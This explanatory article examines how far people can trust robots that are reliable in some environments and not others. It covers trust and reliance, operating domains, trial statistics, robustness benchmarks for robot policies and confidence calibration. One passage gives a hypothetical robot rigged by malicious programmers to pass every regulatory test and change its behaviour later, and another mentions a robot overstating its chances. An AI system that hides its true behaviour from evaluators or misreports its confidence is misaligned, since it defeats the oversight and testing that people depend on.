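# Trustworthiness of semi-autonomous robots that are reliable in some environments and not in others

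## What it means to trust a robot that is competent only in some environments

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its work alone and depends on people for the rest. Most machines called autonomous fit this description. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) observe that the vast majority of autonomous systems under development can operate alone under certain conditions and may need human help under others. Their examples are a space rover that stops and waits for a new plan when its wheel meets unexpected resistance, and a car that asks the driver to take over when the lane markings disappear. Both machines still work, but each has reached an environment in which it performs badly or in which how well it performs is unknown. The environment here includes the place, the weather, the light, nearby objects and people, and the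 state of the robot's own hardware.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around a town. Four in five of its trips run along open pavements, where it succeeds 98% of the time. The rest cross a building site with trenches, loose cables and barriers that workers move from day to day, and there it succeeds 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%. That average is correct but a poor guide to any particular trip, because the robot's chance of success is not 90.4% in either environment. People who work with the robot therefore have to decide where to trust it, as well as whether to trust it at all.

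### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability and reliance

Someone who says they "trust" a robot that is competent only in some environments could mean several things. The easiest to define is that the robot is reliable. *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) quotes an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated period. The conditions matter as much as the probability. The claim "this robot is 98% reliable" is incomplete, and is neither true nor false until someone specifies the conditions, such as "on pavements".

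Competence is similar to reliability, but it also depends on a standard. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it if it is to do its tasks to some desired standard. Someone therefore has to judge whether the measured 98% is good enough, given the consequences of failure.

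Trust and reliance describe the person using the robot. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the machine. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to the act, but other factors can interrupt this sequence. An operator who trusts a machine and means to use it may not have time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on something they do not trust. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) gives the example of people who accept privacy policies they do not trust because they want the service.

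Xie, Bodala and colleagues found the same gap between trust and reliance with a simulated drone in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019). They recruited 400 people online to play a game in which, each round, the player could let the drone act alone or give up three points to take over. Players first saw how the drone did in a search task. One version always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms, while a weaker version succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and failed whenever it rained. Players then decided whether to delegate two new tasks, mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing any results. Their overall trust in the drone correlated strongly with how capable they thought it was and with what they took its aims to be, such as how much risk it would run. But whether they delegated a given task depended on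 their estimates of capability and intention as well as on overall trust. Players who believed that another human was flying the drone reported significantly more trust but did not always delegate more. The stakes were points and a possible ten-dollar bonus, so the experiment is good evidence that trust and reliance are separate but weaker evidence of how much they differ in real work.

Trustworthiness is a property of the thing that people trust or fail to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as distinct from trust, though ideally the two coincide. A robot can deserve more or less trust than it gets, and one that is competent only in some environments can easily be in both positions on the same day.

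### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley named these mismatches in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, and later writers have kept the names. They call overreliance *misuse*, in which people leave to the machine what it does badly, and fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. They call underreliance *disuse*, in which people neglect a machine that would have done the job well. Lee and See describe cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

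Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who ignore the rarity of the event the alarm is meant to detect. For a robot like the delivery robot, that rarity varies from one street to the next. Suppose its alarm goes off before 90% of the trips that will fail and 10% of the trips that will succeed. On pavements, where only 2% of trips fail, about 84% of the alarms are false. On building sites, only about 14% are. A dispatcher who learns on the pavements to ignore the alarm may keep ignoring it on building sites, and so misuse the robot by sending it on trips that will probably fail.

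Parasuraman and Riley add a third failure, *abuse*. Designers and managers, rather than users, commit it when they automate a function without considering the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A company that sends the delivery robot everywhere and keeps one employee to rescue it from trenches has made this mistake, however carefully the employee works.

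Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can fail to match a machine's capability and so lead to misuse or disuse. Trust may be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low overall. (Calibration also has a separate, statistical meaning, which is the agreement between a robot's own confidence and its observed rate of success.) Trust may have poor resolution, so that large differences in capability make only small differences in trust. It may also lack specificity, either because the person does not distinguish one function of the machine from another, or because their trust stays the same when a change in the situation changes the machine's capability. The delivery robot presents this last problem. A dispatcher who has studied its overall record and gives every trip a 90% chance of success has trust that matches the average almost exactly but is too low for every pavement trip and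 too high for every building site trip.

Being wary of automation in general is no substitute for knowing in which environments to trust a particular robot. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. One would expect the reverse. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

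People also struggle to guess where a robot's competence ends. Someone who sees a colleague cross a street with a parcel can infer a good deal about how that colleague would manage on a building site. Israelsen and colleagues argue that this ability does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways, and that the problem is worse because machines generally cannot assess or communicate their own limits. Lee and See name three kinds of information that could help: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Process and purpose are useful for a robot that is reliable only in some environments, because a record of its past trips covers only the kinds of place where it has been. A dispatcher who also knows that the robot steers by a map of fixed kerbs, and that its makers meant it for pavements,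 has a reason to expect trouble on a building site before sending it there.

### Whether a machine can deserve trust at all

Many philosophers think that trusting a robot is a confusion. Viehoff (2023) points out that the most prominent accounts of trust take trust between people as their model, and hold that it consists of reliance plus a further attitude, such as an expectation of good will or a moral expectation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* similarly divides the study of trust in AI into work on reliance and work on an "extra factor", the moral motives behind trust. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have the extra factor and, if it cannot, whether "trustworthy robot" means anything.

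The classic argument that a robot cannot be trusted rests on a distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trusting, she wrote in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Disappointment is the right response when we merely relied on someone. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to machines. When a computer will not start, a lift is out of order, or a dog left alone at home tears up the couch, the owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Ryan argues that AI can meet some of the conditions of trust, since people can have confidence in it, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. But it has no good will towards anyone and no commitments to keep, so people can only rely on it. Ryan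 borrows an example to show that the distinction also applies to people. A sexist employer treats the women on the staff well for fear of legal sanctions. The women can predict this behaviour and rely on it, but they have no reason to trust the employer.

Ryan's position matters in practice because it affects who is held responsible. If people trust the robot itself, then the robot is to blame when a parcel ends up in a trench, and the company that sent it there escapes responsibility. Ryan would rather say that customers rely on the robot and trust, or distrust, the people who built it and run it. This view also fits supervision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain someone's behaviour may rely on that person but do not trust them. So a remote operator who watches every metre of the robot's path across a building site does not trust it there,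 and would not be trusting a human courier watched the same way.

Nickel argues that trusting an artefact involves more than relying on it. People get angry at a car that will not start, whereas someone who had only predicted that it would start should be puzzled or curious. Similarly, nobody who bets on heads has a right to be angry at the coin when it comes down tails, but the same person may reasonably be annoyed when a vending machine fails to register the coin. In both cases the person staked something on how an object would behave, but only the vending machine was supposed to behave that way. On this account, to trust an artefact is to be willing to rely on its performance, to think that relying on it is worthwhile, and to think that one is entitled to the performance because that is what the artefact is for. Nickel also argues that this trust cannot all be reduced to trust in the manufacturer,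 since a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, which is done by the car and not by anyone at the car company.

An obvious objection is that feeling something towards an object does not make the object worthy of that feeling. Nickel largely concedes this, and aims to show only that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. Ryan answers a similar proposal by saying that such "quasi trust" is misplaced. Still, the entitlement account matters for robots of uneven competence, because the entitlement comes from the artefact's function and holds unless there is a specific reason for doubt. If the makers sell the delivery robot for pavements, a customer on an ordinary street is entitled to expect the parcel. A site foreman who has read the manual is not, and has less cause to be angry at the robot than at whoever sent it.

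Devitt takes a two-part model from management research, in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). To show why integrity matters, Devitt imagines a robot that passes every test its regulators can devise, in hundreds of real situations and thousands of simulated ones, because malevolent programmers have set it to change its behaviour later. No amount of evidence about its performance would expose it, but evidence about the programmers could help.

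That is also where the model runs into difficulty, since it is hard to see what character a delivery robot could have. Devitt suggests that integrity may belong to the engineers, designers and companies and not be crucial for the machines themselves. Trust in a robot would then rest on its reliable operation and on the honesty of the organisation behind it. This is close to the view of Ryan, who also accepts trust in companies. However, one part of integrity, truthful reporting, does seem to have a counterpart inside the machine, and it can be tested without settling whether a robot can be honest. If a robot puts its chance of crossing a building site at 98% when the real chance is lower, its report is false whether or not it has motives, and people who act on the report will suffer for it.

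The disagreement over the word "trust" changes little for a dispatcher with a parcel to send. The dispatcher still needs to know when relying on the robot is justified, whether Ryan, Nickel or Devitt is right. The disagreement does affect who must answer for a failure. Ryan insists that the makers and users are responsible, and this seems right whichever account of trust one prefers.

### Trustworthiness that depends on the environment

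Devitt notes that a recruit who completes basic training has earned trust only for certain tasks, alongside certain people and in one kind of setting. Anyone who wants to extend that trust to another domain must justify doing so. Engineers similarly define reliability under "stated conditions". Reliability depends on the robot, the task and the environment, so any trustworthiness that rests on it must be conditional too. But a list of environments with a reliability percentage for each is not enough to decide what to do with a parcel, because someone or something still has to work out which environment the robot is in. On this conditional account, a semi-autonomous robot is trustworthy when it is competent enough for the task in some environment, can tell when it is in that environment, reports this truthfully, and acts on it by going ahead where it is competent and handing over where it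 is not.

If the delivery robot fails at one step, the steps it gets right are wasted. Detecting a building site doesn't help if the robot then reports to the dispatcher that the way is clear, or if it reports the site correctly but drives into it anyway.

When environments are visible in advance, the robot does not need to do the sorting, because a dispatcher with a map can keep it off building sites. The customer's trust then belongs with the robot and the dispatcher together. This solution stops working when a crew digs up a pavement overnight. Another difficulty, according to Basich and colleagues, is that a system's exact competence is very hard to determine at design time, particularly when nobody has fully specified the environment, and developers can overestimate it after early tests. They propose a robot that learns from human feedback how much autonomy each situation allows.

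A simple calculation shows how much the sorting is worth. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 1 and a failed one −9, since a failure may mean a lost parcel, a blocked road or an injury. Suppose also that a trip by a human courier is worth 0.5, after accounting for wages and occasional failures. If the robot's reliability on a trip is *p*, relying on it is worth an average of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9. This exceeds 0.5 only when *p* is above 95%. The robot's reliability is above that threshold on pavements, where a trip is worth 0.8, and far below it on building sites, where a trip is worth −3.

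A second robot is 94% reliable everywhere, which is better than the first robot's average of 90.4%. The table gives the average value of a trip for each robot under three ways of dividing the work.

| Who does the trips | 98% on pavements, 60% on building sites | 94% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does every trip | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Human does every trip | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robot on pavements, human on building sites | 0.74 | 0.42 |

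The first robot has a worse average but yields 0.74, because its failures are concentrated in a place that people can recognise and avoid. The second robot falls just short of the threshold on every trip, so the best option is to leave it in the garage, which yields 0.5. The second would be the better choice for someone who had to use one robot for everything, but nobody has to do that.

Recognition does not have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose the robot never mistakes a pavement for a building site but recognises only some building sites and drives on through the others. Each one it misses reduces the value by 3.5, the difference between the courier's 0.5 and the robot's −3. The robot then has to recognise about two-thirds of them to be worth more than having no robot. The opposite error, a needless handover on a pavement, loses only 0.3. With these values, one missed building site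 (overreliance) does as much damage as nearly twelve needless handovers (underreliance).

The reliability needed to justify relying on a robot rises with the cost of failure. Devitt gives the example of a robot that picks capsicums and drops one in ten, which a farmer might tolerate. If the same algorithms were used to lift children out of a boat, that failure rate would be unacceptable. For the delivery robots, suppose that a failure costs 1 instead of 9, perhaps because the parcels contain only leaflets. Relying on a robot is then worthwhile above 75% reliability. The 94% robot can do every trip and earns 0.88, slightly more than the 0.868 that the uneven robot earns with human help on the building sites. Uneven competence with good self-knowledge is therefore not always better. In this example, the uneven robot does better once a failure costs more than about 1.3. Its lead is largest,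 at about 0.27 a trip, when a failure costs about 7.3, the point at which the 94% robot stops being worth using at all. The lead then shrinks, reaching zero at a cost of 24, where the uneven robot is no better than the courier even on pavements.

These sums use a single figure for all harm, and whoever runs the robot chooses it. Ryan observes that people who never delegate anything to an AI system are also vulnerable to it, and the pedestrian who shares the pavement with the delivery robot has had no say in whether −9 is the right number. The sums also treat "pavement" as a single environment. If a fifth of the pavement trips took place on ice, the robot could be 99.5% reliable on dry pavements and 92% on icy ones and still average 98%. A courier should make the icy trips, but a robot that could only tell pavements from building sites would keep making them.

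Self-knowledge also cannot replace competence. A robot that succeeds on 60% of its trips in every environment, and reports this with perfect accuracy, is honest but still leaves the courier doing all the work. The delivery robot would be nearly as unhelpful in a district under reconstruction, where four trips in five cross building sites and the rest follow a pavement. Even with perfect knowledge of its limits, it would yield an average of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 a trip, compared with 0.5 without a robot. If it could cross building sites as well as it follows pavements, the average would be 0.8.

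## Measuring reliability environment by environment

The calculations about the delivery robot assumed success rates of 98% on pavements and 60% on building sites. For a real robot, someone has to measure these rates by dividing the conditions it will meet into environments and running enough trials in each. No such division covers every condition, and each added environment requires more trials.

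### Specifying an operating domain

Makers of automated road vehicles have the most developed way of dividing the world into environments. For each system, they specify an operational design domain (ODD). The engineering society SAE International defines the term in its standard J3016. As reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the definition covers the operating conditions in which a given driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A simple ODD would be motorways with visible lane markings, in daylight, without snow.

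The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) groups the attributes under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as the type, shape and surface of the road, its edges and signs, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An operating domain can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another. The delivery robot's domain might include pavements, exclude snow, and allow travel after dark only under street lamps.

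ISO distinguishes between a vehicle's operating domain, the conditions in the place where it will work, and the conditions around it at this moment. A robot needs help when the current conditions fall outside its operating domain. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should therefore detect when this happens, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a human driver.

An operating domain is specific to one machine. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) points out that it changes whenever the machine's sensors or design change. Two delivery robots on the same street can therefore have different operating domains. However, ISO covers the vehicle's internal condition only in an optional annex, so a robot with a bent camera bracket could be inside its written operating domain and still be unfit to work.

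ISO concedes that in practice no definition of an operating domain will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle is used. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, compiled a long list of relevant factors and say that any such list is unlikely to be complete. One reason is that conditions combine, so twenty conditions that are each present or absent give more than a million combinations, and nobody can test them all. Another is that the list includes only what its writers thought of. Koopman and Fratrik want developers to state which rare events are still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, but developers can only do that for events they have already imagined. An operating domain is therefore a claim about where a robot works, and the evidence for it has to come from trials.

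### How many trials it takes

Suppose a robot makes *n* independent trips in one environment and none of them fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 trips without a failure. Doing so separately in twenty environments takes about 6,000 trips.

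The tester may need more than 300 trips per environment even if the robot is twice as good as it needs to be. A robot that fails on 0.5% of trips has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 473 trips in all to show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Testing in many environments also makes it more likely that the robot will pass in one of them by luck. If its true failure rate were exactly 1% in all twenty, there would be a 64% chance of a clean run in at least one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in all twenty, the tester needs about 600 clean trips in each, or 12,000 in total.

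The worse a failure would be, the stricter the test has to be. In the earlier example, where a failed delivery was worth −9, the robot was worth using if its reliability was above 95%, and 59 trips without a failure are enough to show that it is. But a robot that succeeds on 98% of trips has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 without a failure, so even this modest test would usually need extending.

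Most robotics experiments are much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten attempts per task and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even 20 successes in 20 attempts put the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval at only 83.2%. Comparing two robots takes even more trials. An experiment needs about 356 trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

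All these figures assume independent trials, but robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that, for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not how many times the robot handles each one. Suppose a robot picks up ten mugs thirty times each without a failure. If it can lift any given mug either always or never, the sample size is ten rather than 300, and it could still be unable to lift up to 26% of mugs. Claims about unfamiliar homes, streets and building sites likewise depend on how many of them were tested.

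Some methods can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores for partial progress with sequential testing, in which the experimenter checks the evidence as it accumulates and stops when there is enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a test of this kind took 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure. Graded scores are more useful for choosing between two robots than for deciding whether to rely on one, because a robot that carries a parcel nine-tenths of the way across a building site has still failed to deliver it. Another method is to add simulated trials to a small number of real ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method reduces the number of real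 trials by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but does not reduce it when they are unrelated.

### What a pooled figure hides

Testing each environment separately takes many trials, but pooling the results can hide how uncertain the failure rate is in an environment with few trials. Suppose a new model of the delivery robot makes 950 trips on pavements and 50 across building sites, and none fails. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% over all 1,000 trips but 5.8% for building sites alone, because only 50 of the trips took place there.

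Both bounds are correct. If one trip in twenty crossed a building site, a robot that failed on 5.8% of those trips and never on pavements would have an overall failure rate of 0.29%. If the company sent it across building sites on half its trips, the overall rate would rise to 2.9%, about ten times the pooled bound, although the robot had not changed. If a failure is worth −9, the 50 clean trips also fall just short of the 59 needed to justify using it on building sites at all.

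The Bayesian version of this calculation starts with a prior distribution over the robot's success rate and updates it after each result. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot memory, uses the common choice of a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the distribution becomes Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1). For 50 clean building site trips this is Beta(51, 1), which gives an expected failure rate of 1.9% and a 95% upper bound of 5.7%, almost the same as before. Under the resulting beta-binomial distribution for future trips, the chance that the next 50 building site trips will all succeed is 51/101, or about 50%. If the company had counted all 1,000 trips as equally informative about building sites, it would have put that chance at 95%.

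The pavement trips can also be counted in part, rather than ignored or counted in full. Suppose someone judges that a pavement trip is a tenth as informative about building sites as a building site trip is. The 950 pavement trips then count as 95 extra building site trips, and the upper bound falls from 5.7% to 2.0%, although the robot has made no more trips on building sites. This reduction depends on the one-tenth weight, which came from a judgment and not from the data. A hierarchical model can estimate how much weight to give results from other environments, based on how widely success rates vary between environments, but it needs results from many environments to do so. It also treats the environments as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results nobody had a reason to expect the robot to do worse in one than in another. This is plainly untrue of pavements and building sites,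 unless the model includes the difference between them.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on 5,699 tasks with only one paired comparison on each, so they had little choice but to share data across tasks. They model the chance of success as σ(θ − β), where θ is the ability of the policy (the program controlling the robot), β is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They first estimate each task's difficulty from a human rating of 1 to 10, then adjust the estimate using the robots' results.

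This makes good use of limited data, but it assumes that a single ability score describes a policy on every task, so a policy that is more likely than another to open a drawer must also be more likely to succeed at everything else. That assumption failed in a separate experiment in the same work. Of two policies trained on the same demonstrations, one opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a holder, while the other never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time.

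### Guarantees for environments nobody has tested

A robot will eventually encounter a street it wasn't tested on. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) show in *PAC-Bayes Control* that a guarantee about its performance is still possible if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. They use "environment" to mean anything outside the robot that affects the result, such as a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to be grasped.

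Their method draws on PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on its training cases. Before training, the designer fixes a distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training on *N* environments turns this into a new distribution P, and the robot picks its policy from P at random. In a simple form of the result, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

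average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N*]

Cost runs from 0 to 1 and can simply be the failure rate. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from P₀. Fitting a policy very closely to its training environments moves the distribution further and so increases the penalty. With 1,000 environments and δ = 1%, the penalty is 6.6 percentage points even if training leaves the distribution unchanged. The 3/*n* rule needs fewer trials, but they must be fresh trials of a finished policy, whereas here the training environments also serve as the evidence.

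Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated obstacle courses to guarantee that a ground robot would cross new courses without a collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. With 2,000 simulated objects, they guaranteed a grasping success rate of 70.6%. They also flew a real drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result fits the guarantee but only weakly confirms it, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

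The 87.9% guarantee covers an average over environments, so a robot could meet it while crashing every time in one kind of environment that made up a tenth of the distribution.

A guarantee of average reliability lapses when the distribution of environments changes. A robot that always succeeds on pavements and always fails on building sites will succeed 95% of the time if one environment in twenty is a building site. If roadworks raise that share to one in two, it will succeed 50% of the time, and nobody could have predicted the drop from data on the old mixture, however much they had. Majumdar and colleagues extend their method to new environments from a different distribution, but any guarantee of this kind needs a limit on how different the distribution can be. In the roadworks example, the mixture has shifted by 45 percentage points, so the failure rate can rise by at most 45 points.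 A company that knew the shift would be no larger could still calculate a weaker guarantee, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that about next year's streets.

### Changing one condition at a time

A tester who cannot rule out distribution shift can at least introduce it deliberately and measure its effects. Most studies that do this use vision-language-action (VLA) policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

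In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such policies, changing one factor at a time. They moved or turned the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced background textures, added image noise, and rearranged the objects or added new ones. Their benchmark contains 10,030 of these altered tasks. The table gives success rates on this benchmark for two of the ten policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and for two that other researchers tested, ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* (2026) and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026).

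| Policy | Original tasks | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

On the original tasks, the success rates of the four policies are within four points of one another. When conditions change, the rates differ greatly, and the ranking of the policies depends on what changed. ΔWAM performs best with a new starting pose and worst with a new layout. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is even more uneven. Its success rate falls by only 1.6 points when the lighting changes, but drops to 9.8% when the camera position changes.

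Some of the high scores are misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and found that its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, policies tended to carry on with the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Rewording the instructions had done little harm because the policies were largely ignoring them. Several policies also coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

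Testing one factor at a time also underestimates how much performance drops when two factors change together. In a separate run, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 61% of its successes after a camera change and 38% after a change of starting pose. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 24% after both changes. Fei and colleagues repeated trials 2,000 times for pairs drawn from six kinds of change, and found that policies consistently did worse than independence predicts. A robot may therefore do worse on a dark building site in the rain than separate tests of darkness, building sites and rain would suggest.

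Newer policies score much higher overall. The best of the original ten scored 69.6% on the full benchmark, while Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report 94.6% in *CogACT2*. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports 95.2% for a system that had no demonstrations or practice. But these are pooled figures, which can hide weak results on one type of change. Camera changes make up about 16% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, so a policy could score 94.6% overall while succeeding on only 66% of the tasks with camera changes.

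The scores also depend on how large a change the experimenters make. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-RIG* by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity, over 881,500 simulated attempts. The changes included shifted cameras, errors in the calibration between camera and arm, a different control rate and worn gripper pads. Average success fell from 93.2% with no change to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the most severe. A claim that a policy "tolerates camera movement" therefore means little unless it gives the size of the movement in degrees or centimetres.

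Wider training helps mainly with the conditions it includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Cui and colleagues then tested how a policy trained on these variations handled hardware faults. It clearly beat the ordinary version when the camera had moved, but did no better when the calibration was off, a fault that leaves the camera image unchanged. Another policy, X-VLA, showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 96.8% of the time with faulty calibration and 32.9% of the time with a turned camera. The two policies would therefore need quite different descriptions of their operating domains.

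### Tests in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Simulations can isolate the effect of a single change, but a real home can differ from the training environments in many ways at once. The company Physical Intelligence tested robots running its π0.5 policy in three homes that were not in the training data by having them put away dishes, laundry and other items. *π0.5* (2025) reports consistent success across a variety of tasks, with ten trials per task. In a related experiment in mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. The policy trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind their arms.

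This is good evidence that varied training helps in new places, but much weaker evidence about how the robot would do in any particular home. If each home counts as one trial and the robot worked in all three, the 95% upper bound on the share of homes where it would not work is 63%. Later experiments have the same problem. *SimVLA* (2026) tested each policy 20 times per task in a mock kitchen and a pantry but only 10 times in a real home, so the place most like ordinary use got the fewest trials. Even if a policy succeeded in all 10 home trials of a task, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%.

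Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators tried eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever was at hand, and two systems attempted it in turn under the same conditions. The operator didn't know which system was which. The design follows *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), which reported more than 600 paired comparisons at seven academic institutions. Five of the systems Nguyen and colleagues tested were VLA policies and three were general-purpose AI models. Two of the general-purpose models made more progress on average than the VLA policies they were compared with.

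No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Operators chose the tasks, as a customer would, so these rates apply to what people thought of asking a robot to do, not to a fixed workload.

The same policies can do far better with demonstrations from the test site. In a second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA policy 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded there on the same robot, and then ran 25 trials. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on a single research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot, but no policy completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid. The tasks differed from those in the first part, so the improvement is not all due to the demonstrations.

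Performance without preparation was also a poor predictor of performance with it. On the single arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLA policies without preparation and first with it. A buyer who wants to know how a robot will perform in a particular warehouse after training there has to test it there once it is trained. Even a perfect score in 25 trials would only show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails at the tested task less than about 11% of the time.

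## When a robot's confidence counts as calibrated

Trials give a robot's makers a success rate for each environment they tested. Before a particular task, the robot has to turn that record, and whatever its sensors detect, into a single number: its confidence, meaning its own estimate of the probability that it will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a robot's confidence as perfectly calibrated when, for every level *c*,

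P(success | confidence = *c*) = *c*

A robot's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns an 80% chance of success. Calibration is a property of many reports taken together, because a single task either succeeds or fails and so cannot show whether an estimate of 80% was right.

A robot's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping a dispatcher decide which trips to give to a courier. The delivery robot succeeds on 90.4% of its trips, so its confidence would be calibrated if it reported 90.4% before every trip. But because its confidence would be the same each time, it would lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates attempts that will succeed from attempts that will fail.

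### Scoring a robot's reports

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *N* attempts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence *f̄ₖ* in each bin with the fraction of attempts *ȳₖ* that succeeded. With *nₖ* attempts in bin *k*,

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) |*f̄ₖ* − *ȳₖ*|

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure received lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every failure received lower confidence than every success.

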